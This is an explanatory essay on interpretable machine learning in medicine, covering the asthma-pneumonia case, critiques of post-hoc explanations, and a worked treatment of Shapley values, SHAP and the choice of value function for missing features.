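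Their worry turned out to be reasonable. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the records of 14,199 patients from the project, of whom about 11% had died. They trained a new kind of readable model on 9,847 of these patients and tested it on the other 4,352. The model has a term for each of 46 features and ten more for pairs of features, and its prediction is their sum:

log-odds of death = baseline + one term for each feature + terms for selected pairs

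Log-odds express a probability in a form where separate contributions can be added. Each term is a graph or a small heat map, which an expert can redraw or set to zero without changing the others. The asthma term was again negative, and so were the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, get earlier or more aggressive care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the old neural network had probably also learned the chest pain pattern, but nobody knew because the rule-based system had no rule about it.

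One could object that the model was not wrong. Asthmatic patients were less likely to die under ordinary care, and the mistake would have been to use that fact to decide who could safely stay at home. Someone who had thought carefully about what the records could show might have seen this without looking inside any model. Caruana partly agrees. In his slides for a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, he calls the model a good one for health insurers that needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

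Still, the project's researchers noticed the problem when they read the rule, and no one noticed the similar pattern for chest pain until a readable model displayed it. The case supports premise 3, with a qualification. Seeing the basis of the prediction showed the researchers that it would be wrong to act on it, but didn't show that the prediction was false.

The researchers who caught the error had time to examine the whole model. A physician using an attribution sees one patient at a time, and would normally notice an asthma entry only when the patient had asthma. The researchers could also see the basis of the prediction because the model was readable, so the case doesn't show that an attribution calculated for a black box would have revealed it.

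Seeing the basis of a prediction can also show a user what the model leaves out. Rudin reports that COMPAS, the score American courts use to estimate the risk of re-arrest, doesn't include the seriousness of the current crime. Judges have to combine that with the score themselves, and she suspects that many don't know this. With a readable model, they would see the omission and could allow for it.

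### When a correct basis looks wrong

Users can only check a prediction against what they believe, and the model is sometimes right when they are wrong. The pneumonia model gives a lower risk to patients who had no blood urea nitrogen test. Caruana and colleagues suggest that this is because doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy. A physician who doesn't see this may think it absurd that a missing test should count in a patient's favor. If she overrode the model whenever it used a missing test, she would make worse decisions.

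People can just as easily trust an incorrect prediction because its basis sounds medically plausible, as the theory behind radical mastectomy did. Some users also have too little relevant knowledge to check the basis at all, like most of the clinicians who saw organ and tissue measurements in the display for a wasting syndrome.

A defender of premise 3 can reply that a surprising basis is a reason to investigate before overriding the prediction. In the asthma case, the researchers found out why the rule held before deciding what to do about it. But a physician with a deteriorating patient may have only a few minutes to investigate.

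The asthma case makes it plausible that knowledgeable people can use the basis of a prediction to judge whether to trust it. Experiments are needed to test whether ordinary users do this often enough to make better decisions. The two studies of feature-based explanations that Raees and Papangelis list as evidence on this question found no effect on appropriate reliance.

### Whether an attribution shows the basis

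Rudin argues that an explanation added afterwards must be wrong somewhere, which is an objection to premise 4. If explanations agree with the model 90% of the time, they are wrong the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which ones are wrong. She concludes that the user can trust neither the explanations nor the model.

This seems too strong. Doctors use laboratory tests with known error rates, and an explanation that was usually faithful could be useful in the same way. However, it would be much less useful if its errors fell mainly on unusual patients, for whom doctors need it most. Similar outputs are also weak evidence that two models reach them in the same way. Rudin thinks the news organization ProPublica overlooked this when it built a simple formula to imitate COMPAS, found that the formula depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too.

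Most coalition-based methods avoid that mistake because they run the black box itself, not an imitation of it, on altered inputs. They can still misrepresent the black box, depending on how they treat the features they leave out, and only technical tests can show how badly.

Even a faithful attribution shows the basis of a prediction only in a limited sense. For an asthmatic patient, it might show that asthma lowered the predicted risk by three percentage points, but it wouldn't include intensive care, so the physician would have to supply that explanation herself. Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* summarizes the argument of critics of explainable AI in health care, who use "ersatz understanding" for the false impression that one now understands the black box better. A physician who sees that asthma lowered the risk but doesn't ask why gains nothing from the attribution.

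Rudin proposes replacing black-box models with readable ones. Her example is a three-rule model that predicts re-arrest within two years from age, sex and number of earlier offenses. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. She suggests that governments could forbid black-box models for certain serious decisions when a readable model performs equally well.

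The pneumonia results support her. The readable model had an area under the curve of 0.857, slightly higher than the 0.846 and 0.849 of the two less readable methods. Caruana and colleagues got a similar result when they predicted which patients would return to a large hospital within 30 days. Their readable model reached 0.783, and boosted trees, the same general type of model as eCART, reached 0.784.

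For readable models of this kind, premise 4 is true by construction, because the contributions shown to the user are the numbers the model adds up. But there can be too many to show, as in the readmission model, which has more than 4,000 terms. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, Caruana and colleagues display the six largest contributions, mostly counts of earlier hospital stays. Together these raise the log-odds by about 1.5, out of a total difference of about 5 between the average patient's risk and this patient's. A physician who found all six sensible would therefore have checked less than a third of what raised the prediction.

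### Validation instead of explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, deny that attributions can give a clinician good grounds for trusting an individual prediction. They argue that current explanation techniques fail in ways that cause problems for decisions about individual patients. While suitable techniques are lacking, they recommend rigorous validation, both internal (on data from the same source as the training records) and external (on data from elsewhere), and warn against requiring clinical models to be explainable.

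Validation has the advantage of testing whether predictions are right, without depending on anyone's sense of what looks reasonable. It showed that the ADHERE tree for heart failure performed poorly in Brazil, which nobody could have detected by reading the tree's three questions. Validation supports what Jacovi and colleagues call extrinsic trust, but only if the test cases resemble those the model will be used on later.

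The asthma rule would have passed internal validation, and also external validation at any hospital that sent asthmatic patients to intensive care. Testing alone would have caught it only if researchers had let the model decide who was admitted and then counted the deaths. The original project planned a clinical trial, but researchers kept the neural network out of it because they had read the rule.

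Validation is therefore a better reason to trust a model than an attribution is, and for most predictions a physician may need nothing else. An attribution could help when she knows a relevant fact that is missing from the records, but only if it describes the model's behavior correctly and she recognizes what is wrong with that behavior.

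## Dividing one prediction among its features with the Shapley value

A simple way to measure how much a feature contributed to a prediction is to withhold it from the model and see how much the output changes. This works badly when features interact, because the effect of withholding one depends on which others the model has.

### When either symptom is enough

Suppose a screening model outputs 1 if a patient has a fever, a cough or both, and 0 otherwise. For a patient with both, the output stays at 1 if we withhold either symptom, because the other is enough. Withholding one feature at a time therefore gives each symptom a contribution of zero, although the two symptoms are the only reason the model flagged the patient.

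Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, used the logical expression "1 OR 1" to make this point against two explanation methods from 2008 that varied one feature at a time. They instead considered the expected output with neither symptom known, with one known and with both known. If all four combinations of symptoms are equally likely, three of them lead to a flag, so the expected output with neither symptom known is 3/4. Learning that either symptom is present raises it to 1, and learning about the other then adds nothing. Since the two symptoms are interchangeable, they split the increase of 1/4 equally, and each gets 1/8.

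The one-at-a-time method makes the opposite error when the rule requires both symptoms. The expected output is 1/4 with neither symptom known, 1/2 with one known and 1 with both. Withholding either symptom lowers the output by 1/2, so the two contributions add up to 1, but the prediction is only 3/4 above its starting point. The method counts the joint effect twice here, while it misses it entirely in the fever-or-cough case.

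### A prediction as a coalitional game

In game theory, a coalitional game consists of a set N of n players and a rule that assigns a worth to every coalition of players, with the empty coalition worth zero. In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the worth of the whole group among its members.

To apply it to a prediction, we treat the features of one case as the players. The value function v gives the model's output when only the features in a coalition S are known. Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so v(S) has to come from some further calculation, but for now we can take its values as given. The output with no features known, v(∅), is the base value, and v(N) is the actual prediction. A coalition is worth the distance it moves the output from the base value:

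worth of S = v(S) − v(∅)

The amount to divide is therefore the prediction minus the base value. Each patient is a separate game because the players are that patient's own feature values, such as age and scan result.

The marginal contribution of feature i to a coalition S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in output when i joins. The Shapley value of i, written φᵢ, is a weighted average of its marginal contributions to all the coalitions S that do not contain it:

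φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of features in S, and n! is n × (n − 1) × … × 1, the number of ways to order n features.

Each weight is the probability that feature i joins exactly the coalition S when the features become known one at a time in random order. The members of S must come before i, in any of |S|! orders, and the remaining features must come after it, in any of (n − |S| − 1)! orders. The product of these two counts, divided by the n! possible orders of all the features, gives the probability. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random.

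Feature i is equally likely to take any position in the order, so the coalitions of each size have a total weight of 1/n. With three features, the empty coalition has a weight of 1/3, each of the two single features has 1/6, and the pair has 1/3. What a feature adds on its own therefore counts exactly as much as what it adds to all the others together. Ferrettini and colleagues describe the weights instead as a penalty based on the idea that a change counts for more when a feature makes it in a large group, but the formula doesn't weight changes that way.

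### Three features of a hospital patient

Suppose a hospital model estimates the probability that a patient will deteriorate from three features: age (A), the severity of a chest scan (S) and diabetes (D). For one elderly diabetic patient with a bad scan, it predicts 0.86. The value function gives these outputs:

| Known features | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| A | 0.50 |
| S | 0.60 |
| D | 0.40 |
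| A and S | 0.80 |
| A and D | 0.56 |
| S and D | 0.60 |
| A, S and D | 0.86 |

The base value is 0.40, so there is 0.46 to divide. Three features can become known in six orders. In the order A, S, D, age raises the output from 0.40 to 0.50, scan severity raises it to 0.80, and diabetes raises it to 0.86. The other rows follow in the same way:

| Order | A adds | S adds | D adds |
|---|---|---|---|
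| A, S, D | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| A, D, S | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| S, A, D | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| S, D, A | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| D, A, S | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| D, S, A | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Total | 1.08 | 1.50 | 0.18 |
| Average (total ÷ 6) | **0.18** | **0.25** | **0.03** |

The three averages are the Shapley values, and they add up to 0.46. The formula gives the same values without listing the orders. The Shapley value for age is 1/3 × 0.10 + 1/6 × 0.20 + 1/6 × 0.16 + 1/3 × 0.26 = 0.18.

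Simpler methods do not divide the 0.46 correctly. Withholding one feature at a time from the full set gives 0.26 for age, 0.30 for scan severity and 0.06 for diabetes, which add up to 0.62. Adding each feature alone to an empty set gives 0.10, 0.20 and 0, which add up to 0.30.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko give another way to calculate the shares, which shows where diabetes gets its 0.03. They define the interaction of a group of features as the part of the group's worth that its smaller subgroups do not account for. Age alone is worth 0.10 and scan severity alone 0.20. Together they are worth 0.40, so their interaction is 0.10. Diabetes alone is worth nothing, but age and diabetes together are worth 0.16, which is 0.06 more than age alone. All the other interactions are zero. Štrumbelj and Kononenko split each interaction equally among the features involved and prove that the result is always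 the Shapley value:

- age: 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.18
- scan severity: 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25
- diabetes: 0.03

Diabetes thus gets half of an effect that appears only when the patient's age is also known.

### How a waterfall chart shows the result

A waterfall chart presents the shares as a series of steps from the base value to the prediction. Each bar begins where the previous one ended. For this patient, with the largest share first, it looks like this:

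```
Scan severity   █████████████████████████                       +0.25
Age                                      ██████████████████     +0.18
Diabetes                                                   ███  +0.03
                0.40                                      0.86
```

A physician can see that the model starts from a risk of 40%, that the scan accounts for more than half of the increase, and that diabetes hardly matters. If a feature had lowered the risk, its bar would run to the left.

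The bars in the chart show averages over all six orders, so the intermediate totals do not correspond to any prediction. The total after the first two bars is 0.83, which a physician might mistake for the risk the model would give if the patient's diabetes were unknown. That risk is actually 0.80. The first bar ends at 0.65, but the model's output with only the scan known is 0.60.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) illustrate their method with a similar diagram in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP. Their diagram adds features in a single order, so each point in it is the expected output for some coalition. They explain in the caption that when the order matters, SHAP values come from averaging over all possible orders.

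### The four axioms

Averaging over orders is one way to divide the 0.46, and there are infinitely many others. Shapley's argument for his rule was that it is the only one with certain properties, or axioms. Textbooks usually list four:

- **Efficiency.** The shares add up to the whole sum: φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = v(N) − v(∅).
- **Symmetry.** Two players who add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S that contains neither i nor j, then φᵢ = φⱼ.
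- **Null player.** A player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ = 0.
- **Additivity.** If the same players play two games, their shares in the combined game are the sums of their shares in each: φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w).

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Shapley value* gives only three axioms, as Shapley did, because his version of efficiency already implies that null players get nothing.

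The hospital example shows why only one rule can satisfy all four properties. Its worths are the sum of four simple games, one for each interaction. One of these games assigns 0.06 to any coalition that includes both age and diabetes, and zero to all others. Scan severity is a null player in that game, so it gets zero. Age and diabetes are interchangeable, so they get equal shares. By efficiency, those shares add up to 0.06, so each is 0.03. The same reasoning determines the shares in the other three games, and by additivity, each feature's total is the sum of its shares in all four. Every coalitional game breaks down into simple games like these, so the same argument applies to all of them.

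Shapley's original theorem covered games in which merging two separate coalitions never reduces their total value. Predictions often violate this condition. In the fever-or-cough example, each symptom is worth 1/4 alone, but together they are worth only 1/4. Later proofs extended the theorem to all coalitional games, so it applies to predictions.

### What the axioms mean for a prediction

Efficiency means that the features' shares add up to the difference between the prediction and the base value. Štrumbelj and Kononenko argue that this fixed total makes the shares easier to compare between patients and between models.

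Symmetry means that two features that affect the output in the same way get the same number, as the fever and the cough do with 1/8 each. A physician might want to give more credit to a disease than to the abnormal blood test it caused, but symmetry rules this out if the two affect the output in the same way.

The null player axiom keeps irrelevant features out of the explanation, but whether a feature that the model never uses counts as a null player depends on how one calculates v.

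Additivity is the hardest axiom to justify. It makes sense if the players are companies with two joint projects, since it shouldn't matter whether they settle the accounts separately or together. For predictions, it means that if a model adds up the outputs of two smaller models, each feature's attribution must be the sum of its attributions in the smaller models. This is convenient for anyone who writes software to explain a model such as eCART, which adds up the outputs of many trees. But a physician sees a single score and has no obvious reason to care about this property. Štrumbelj and Kononenko explain what efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom mean for a prediction, but not what additivity means.

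Additivity also depends on the scale. Boosted trees that predict a probability usually add up their outputs as log-odds and then convert the total to a probability. The shares of the separate trees therefore add up on the log-odds scale but generally not on the probability scale. We cannot use the axiom to decide which scale to explain.

Without additivity, the other three axioms allow some poor explanations. For example, they allow a rule that divides the sum equally among all features that are not null players. Each feature of the hospital patient would then get about 0.15, and diabetes would appear to matter as much as the scan.

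*Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) makes the Shapley value easier to defend. It shows that the axioms need to hold only for the game in question, versions of it in which only some of the players can contribute, and games built from these by addition and subtraction. We therefore don't need to assume anything about how attributions for unrelated models combine, although we still need additivity within this smaller family.

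Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, replaced additivity with strong monotonicity. Under this axiom, if player i adds at least as much to every coalition in game v as in game w, then i's share in v must be at least as large as in w. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity. These three axioms imply the null player axiom.

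Equal division fails this test. Suppose the hospital retrains its model, and a bad scan now adds 0.09 more to every coalition than before, while nothing else changes. Equal division would raise the share of diabetes from about 0.15 to about 0.18, although diabetes adds the same amount as before. The Shapley value gives the whole increase to the scan and leaves diabetes at 0.03.

For predictions, Young's argument is better than the one from additivity. He points out that his proof works under a weaker assumption, that a player's share depends only on that player's marginal contributions. A physician who asks how much diabetes mattered could accept that without thinking about sums of models.

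### Lundberg and Lee's three properties

Lundberg and Lee present the theory in terms closer to machine learning. They treat an explanation as a small model in its own right, with the form

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₙzₙ

where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, and φ₀ is the base value. They call methods of this form additive feature attribution methods, and they state three properties that such a method should have.

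Local accuracy, another name for efficiency, requires the explanation to equal the model's output when all the patient's features are present. Consistency, which is Young's strong monotonicity, requires that a feature's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination.

Missingness requires a feature that is absent from the case itself to get an attribution of zero. It resembles the null player axiom, but that axiom covers features that are present and have no effect. Shapley's theory has no equivalent of missingness because it has no absent players, and Lundberg and Lee needed the property to carry the theory over to their kind of explanation.

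They claimed that only the Shapley value has all three properties. Young's theorem also requires symmetry, but they argued that consistency already implies it in this setting. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, showed that this is wrong.

His counterexample is a method that puts the features in one fixed order and credits each with what it adds in that order. In the hospital example, this means using one row of the table and ignoring the other five. The row for D, S, A gives 0.26 to age, 0.20 to scan severity and nothing to diabetes. These add up to 0.46, so the method has local accuracy. Absent features get zero by definition. The method is also consistent, because each share is a single marginal contribution and cannot fall if all of that feature's contributions stay the same or rise.

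Dividing the prediction by a single fixed order is not symmetric. In the fever-or-cough example, if fever comes first, it gets the whole 1/4 and cough gets nothing, although the rule treats the two symptoms alike. The Shapley value averages over the orders to make the division symmetric.

This counterexample comes from a bachelor's thesis, which is not peer-reviewed, but anyone can check it by hand. Lundberg and Lee concluded from their theorem that any method not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency. The counterexample also refutes that conclusion, because the fixed-order method violates neither.

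Van Batenburg also found that their formula, as printed, gives the wrong total when some features are absent. In his example with two features present and one absent, the shares add up to 1 when they should add up to 2. His corrected theorem restores symmetry, but applies symmetry and consistency only to present features. Without that restriction, an absent feature that behaved exactly like a present one would have to get a share of zero and also the same share as the present one.

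Shapley values satisfy symmetry regardless, but anyone who defends SHAP as the only method with the right properties has to count symmetry among those properties.

### From Štrumbelj and Kononenko to SHAP

Kononenko, a computer scientist in Ljubljana, had also developed one of the 2008 methods that varied a single feature at a time, with Marko Robnik-Šikonja. In 2009 he and Štrumbelj proposed looking at every subset of the features instead, and retrained the model on each one to see what it would predict. This solved the fever-or-cough problem, but it required access to the training data, and the number of subsets doubled with every added feature.

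Their 2010 paper connected the method to the Shapley value. It also averaged the existing model's outputs over possible values of the withheld features instead of retraining the model, and introduced a way to estimate the shares from a random sample of orders.

The same procedure now worked for any type of classifier, so Štrumbelj and Kononenko could compare how different models treated the same case. For a woman traveling in third class on the *Titanic*, a neural network predicted a lower chance of survival than a simpler statistical model did, and the attributions showed that third class lowered the network's prediction much more. They also explained a prediction that a patient's breast cancer would probably not return. The small number of lymph nodes with cancer supported this prediction most, while the high proportion of removed nodes that had cancer counted against it. They report that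 oncologists found such explanations very useful, but give no measurements to support this.

*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a forerunner of the SHAP paper, extended this method to cover a range of others. The following year, Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods produce additive explanations. Three already used Shapley's equations; the others were LIME and two methods for neural networks. Lundberg and Lee proposed SHAP values as the common standard that all six approximate, and offered new ways to estimate them.

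Their paper had more than 29,000 citations by October 2025, according to van Batenburg. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) still lists feature attributions among the common forms of explanation, but warns that explanations added after training can be misleading or unstable.

SHAP uses the same formula as the 2010 method but a different value function. Štrumbelj and Kononenko treated all possible values of a withheld feature as equally likely. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's expected output given the known features, so a withheld blood pressure would take values typical of patients who share those features. The two methods can therefore give the same patient different attributions for the same prediction, even though both satisfy all four of Shapley's axioms.

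## What it means to leave a feature out

In the hospital example, we took the value function's outputs as given. To calculate them for a real model, we have to decide what to put in the age field when we treat age as unknown. Leaving the field blank doesn't solve the problem, because a model may use a blank as information, as the pneumonia model did with missing blood urea nitrogen tests.

Researchers have used at least five value functions, each of which fills the gap differently.

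### A patient with two identical features

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example small enough to work out by hand. A model has two yes-or-no features that are always equal, and its output depends on only one of them.

Suppose x₁ is 1 if a patient's record contains a diagnosis of diabetes, and x₂ is 1 if the patient is enrolled at the diabetes clinic. Half of the hospital's patients have both and the other half have neither. The model flags a patient by copying the diagnosis, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. We want to explain why it output 1 for a patient with features (1, 1).

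With two features there are only two orders to average over:

φ₁ = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

φ₂ = ½ [v({2}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1, 2}) − v({1})]

All five value functions output 1 whenever the diagnosis is known. They differ only in their output when nothing is known, v(∅), and when only enrollment is known, v({2}).

In the formulas below, x stands for this patient's values, X for those of a random patient, S for the known features and R for the rest. E means an average over patients.

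**A fixed baseline.** We choose a reference case b and take the missing values from it:

v(S) = f(x_S, b_R)

If the reference is a patient with neither feature, (0, 0), the model outputs 0 when nothing is known. It also outputs 0 when only enrollment is known, because its input is then (0, 1) and its output comes from the diagnosis value, 0. The diagnosis gets a share of 1 and enrollment gets 0.

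The result depends on the baseline. If we choose (1, 1) instead, the patient matches the baseline, so both shares are zero. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, think this dependence can be useful. For a rejected loan applicant, they suggest a baseline with the applicant's own age, so that age gets no share and the explanation covers only things the applicant could change. But they acknowledge that someone has to choose the baseline and that the user has to keep it in mind when reading the result.

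**The marginal average.** We fill in the missing values from randomly chosen patients, ignoring what we know about this one:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

With nothing known, the average output is 0.5. If only enrollment is known, the diagnosis still comes from a random patient, so the average stays at 0.5. The diagnosis gets a share of 0.5, and enrollment gets 0.

Sundararajan and Najmi describe this as using a random baseline. For half of the patients, the baseline is (0, 0), which gives shares of (1, 0). For the other half, it is (1, 1), which gives shares of (0, 0). The average is (0.5, 0).

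**The conditional average.** We average the model's output over only those patients who match this one on the known features:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Everyone enrolled at the clinic has a diagnosis, so knowing that someone is enrolled raises the average output from 0.5 to 1. Each feature gets 0.25. Lundberg and Lee chose this definition for SHAP but approximated it with the marginal average because it was difficult to compute.

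**Retraining.** We train a new model, f_S, on the known features alone:

v(S) = f_S(x_S)

Suppose the outcome always matched the diagnosis in the old records. A model trained on no features can only predict the average, 0.5. A model trained on enrollment alone learns to copy enrollment, so it outputs 1 for this patient. The shares are again 0.25 each.

Retraining and the conditional average agree here because, with enough data and an accurate deployed model, both give roughly the average outcome among patients with the same known features. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) notes that the conditional average is the prediction with the smallest average squared error. A model retrained to minimize that error therefore approaches the average outcome for those patients as the data grows. If the deployed model predicts accurately, its average output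 for them is the same number.

**A causal intervention.** We imagine changing the known features in the real world, and let the others respond:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

The *do* notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and means setting a value instead of observing it. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) describes this version as generating the missing features according to the causal structure of the data.

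If doctors enroll patients because they have a diagnosis, enrolling a random patient would not give that patient diabetes. The average output would stay at 0.5, and the shares would be (0.5, 0). If the clinic instead enrolls patients first and then enters a diagnosis in each of their records, enrolling a patient would set the diagnosis to 1, and the shares would be (0.25, 0.25). We cannot tell from the records which is true, because the two features are equal for every patient in both cases.

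| Value function | Output with nothing known | Output with only enrollment known | Share of diagnosis | Share of enrollment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional average | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Retraining | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Causal, diagnosis leads to enrollment | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Causal, enrollment leads to diagnosis | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

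Every row satisfies Shapley's axioms, which don't specify how to obtain v. Sundararajan and Najmi see having so many versions as "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". They prove uniqueness for the fixed baseline by adding axioms about the model itself. One, for example, requires that temperature get the same share whether it is measured in Fahrenheit or Celsius. The proof takes the baseline as given, though, so it doesn't help anyone choose one.

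The term "interventional" is also confusing because it has two meanings. Many researchers use it for the marginal average, because that average describes what happens when someone changes the model's inputs. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* uses it for changes in the real world. A reader has to check the formula to know which is meant.

### Credit for a feature the model never reads

The conditional average gives enrollment half the credit, even though the model would give the same output if the hospital deleted that column. Janzing and colleagues consider this a mistake. The null player axiom doesn't rule out this credit, because learning enrollment reveals the diagnosis and so changes v.

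They trace the mistake to confusing a patient's actual characteristics with the numbers entered into the program. Enrollment is associated with diabetes in patients, but entering a 1 for enrollment has no effect on the program's output. Measuring an input's effect on the output means changing that input while leaving the others distributed as they normally are, which gives the marginal average. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's approximation was right but their definition was wrong, and estimating the conditional average more accurately makes SHAP worse.

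Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in real data. They trained a linear model on 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. Training set the weights of seven of the ten features to zero, leaving only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. The conditional average still gave nonzero shares to the seven unused features, while the fixed baseline gave them zero. They warn that an auditor who checks whether a model uses a forbidden feature could wrongly conclude that it does.

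Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, see an advantage in giving credit to a feature the model does not use. They used survey data on 25,535 Americans to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not use BMI, but BMI received credit under the conditional average because it is correlated with the features the model did use. They suggest this could expose a model that excludes a sensitive feature but depends on it indirectly through others. For example, a lender might remove race from its model but keep postal code, which can be correlated with race.

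An auditor cannot tell from a conditional attribution which of these has happened. Suppose the hospital replaces its model with one that uses enrollment but not the diagnosis. The conditional shares remain (0.25, 0.25), because each feature can still be inferred from the other. The marginal shares switch from (0.5, 0) to (0, 0.5). Someone checking whether a program uses a particular field needs the marginal average or a fixed baseline. Someone looking for a stand-in for race could use the conditional average, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that other methods, such as checking the correlations directly, would also find it.

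The conditional shares also depend on which features we include in the explanation. When Chen and colleagues added BMI to the list, the shares of the other four features fell, although the model had not changed. If we keep the same list throughout, the conditional average is additive, since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. This weakens one of Sundararajan and Najmi's objections, that the conditional average violates additivity, because their example uses one feature to explain each of two small models and two features to explain their sum.

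Retraining departs further from the model that the hospital uses. The output for "enrollment only" comes from a different model, which has never scored a patient. A model retrained without blood pressure may put more weight on heart rate, and the result shows how well heart rate can replace blood pressure. This can help a hospital decide whether it can stop collecting a measurement. But it describes all the models that could have been trained on these records, and a physician has to decide whether to act on the output of one of them. Retraining is also impractical with many features, since covering every combination of eCART's 97 would require more than 10²⁹ models.

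### Patients who cannot exist

The marginal average avoids giving credit to unused features, but it does so by running the model on combinations of features that may not occur in any patient. In the diabetes example, it runs the model on someone enrolled at the clinic without a diagnosis, although no such patient exists. A model might also use both a patient's current respiratory rate and the highest rate of the past day. If we keep a current rate of 30 and draw the other value at random, we may get a highest rate of 18, which is impossible.

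This is the main objection of Aas, Jullum and Løland, Norwegian statisticians who in 2019 proposed better ways to estimate the conditional average. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), they argued that, for risk management, the marginal average can give highly correlated features implausibly large attributions. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for computing conditional attributions, says that the model's output for such combinations has little practical relevance because nothing like them appeared in training.

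The diabetes example shows what is at stake. Four different models would give the same output for every real patient. One copies the diagnosis, another copies enrollment, a third requires both, and a fourth accepts either. Their marginal attributions for our patient are:

| Model | Share of diagnosis | Share of enrollment |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the diagnosis | 0.5 | 0 |
| Copies enrollment | 0 | 0.5 |
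| Requires both | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Accepts either | 0.25 | 0.25 |

These differences come entirely from what the models would do with patients who don't exist. The conditional average gives (0.25, 0.25) for all four.

A defender of the marginal average can reply that the four programs are different, and that the differences may start to matter. If the clinic begins to enroll patients without diabetes, the model that copies enrollment will flag them and the model that copies the diagnosis won't. A physician who knows about the new policy would want to know which model she has. The reply is less convincing for combinations that will never occur, such as the impossible respiratory rates. A complicated model's output for those combinations is largely an accident of training, yet it affects the shares that the physician sees. A developer can even build a model to look harmless when explained by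 methods of this kind.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* mentions a compromise that computes the marginal quantity but uses only realistic combinations of feature values. This compromise doesn't resolve the disagreement when two features are duplicates. If a patient is enrolled, the only realistic way to complete the record is to add a diagnosis, so enrollment would get credit again.

The conditional average depends on the distribution of the missing features given the known ones. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out that this distribution is usually unknown and has to be estimated. Looking up matching patients often fails because few patients share exactly the same laboratory values. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if every value in a patient's record is unique, any single feature matches only that patient. The first feature in each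 order then gets the entire difference, and averaging over the orders gives all the features equal shares, regardless of how the model uses them.

One solution is to average over similar patients instead of identical ones. Sundararajan and Najmi tried this with two settings, counting values as matching if they were within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of each other. The two settings gave different attributions, and the researchers saw no clear way to decide how much to smooth. Other researchers assume the features follow a bell-shaped distribution or train a neural network to fill in the gaps. In each case, the explanation depends on a second model that the user can't see either.

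### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that neither average is right in general. They call the marginal average "true to the model" because it describes how a particular program uses its inputs. The conditional average is "true to the data" because it describes how features relate to the prediction in the population, even if the program doesn't use them.

Marginal and conditional shares can differ even in a linear model. Suppose a model adds x₁, 2x₂ and 3x₃, where each feature has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. For a case in which all three equal 1, the marginal shares are 1, 2 and 3. In a linear model, each marginal share is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, so correlations have no effect. If the features are normally distributed and only x₂ and x₃ are correlated, with a correlation of ρ, the conditional shares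 are 1, 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. With a correlation of 0.8, they are 1, 2.4 and 2.6. As the correlation approaches 1, the shares of x₂ and x₃ both approach 2.5, an equal split of their combined credit.

Chen and colleagues then compared the two averages on problems in lending and cancer research. For the lending problem, they trained a logistic regression to predict default using records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by their shares, then replaced up to ten of them with the average value, one after another, to see how quickly the predicted risk fell. The risk fell much further when they followed the marginal ranking.

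This result was nearly guaranteed because, in a linear model, setting a feature to its average changes the log-odds by exactly that feature's marginal share. The experiment does show that the conditional ranking can lead applicants to change something the model doesn't use, but it doesn't show that real applicants could follow the marginal advice. An applicant who gets a better-paid job may have to move or take out a car loan, and predicting the result would require the causal value function.

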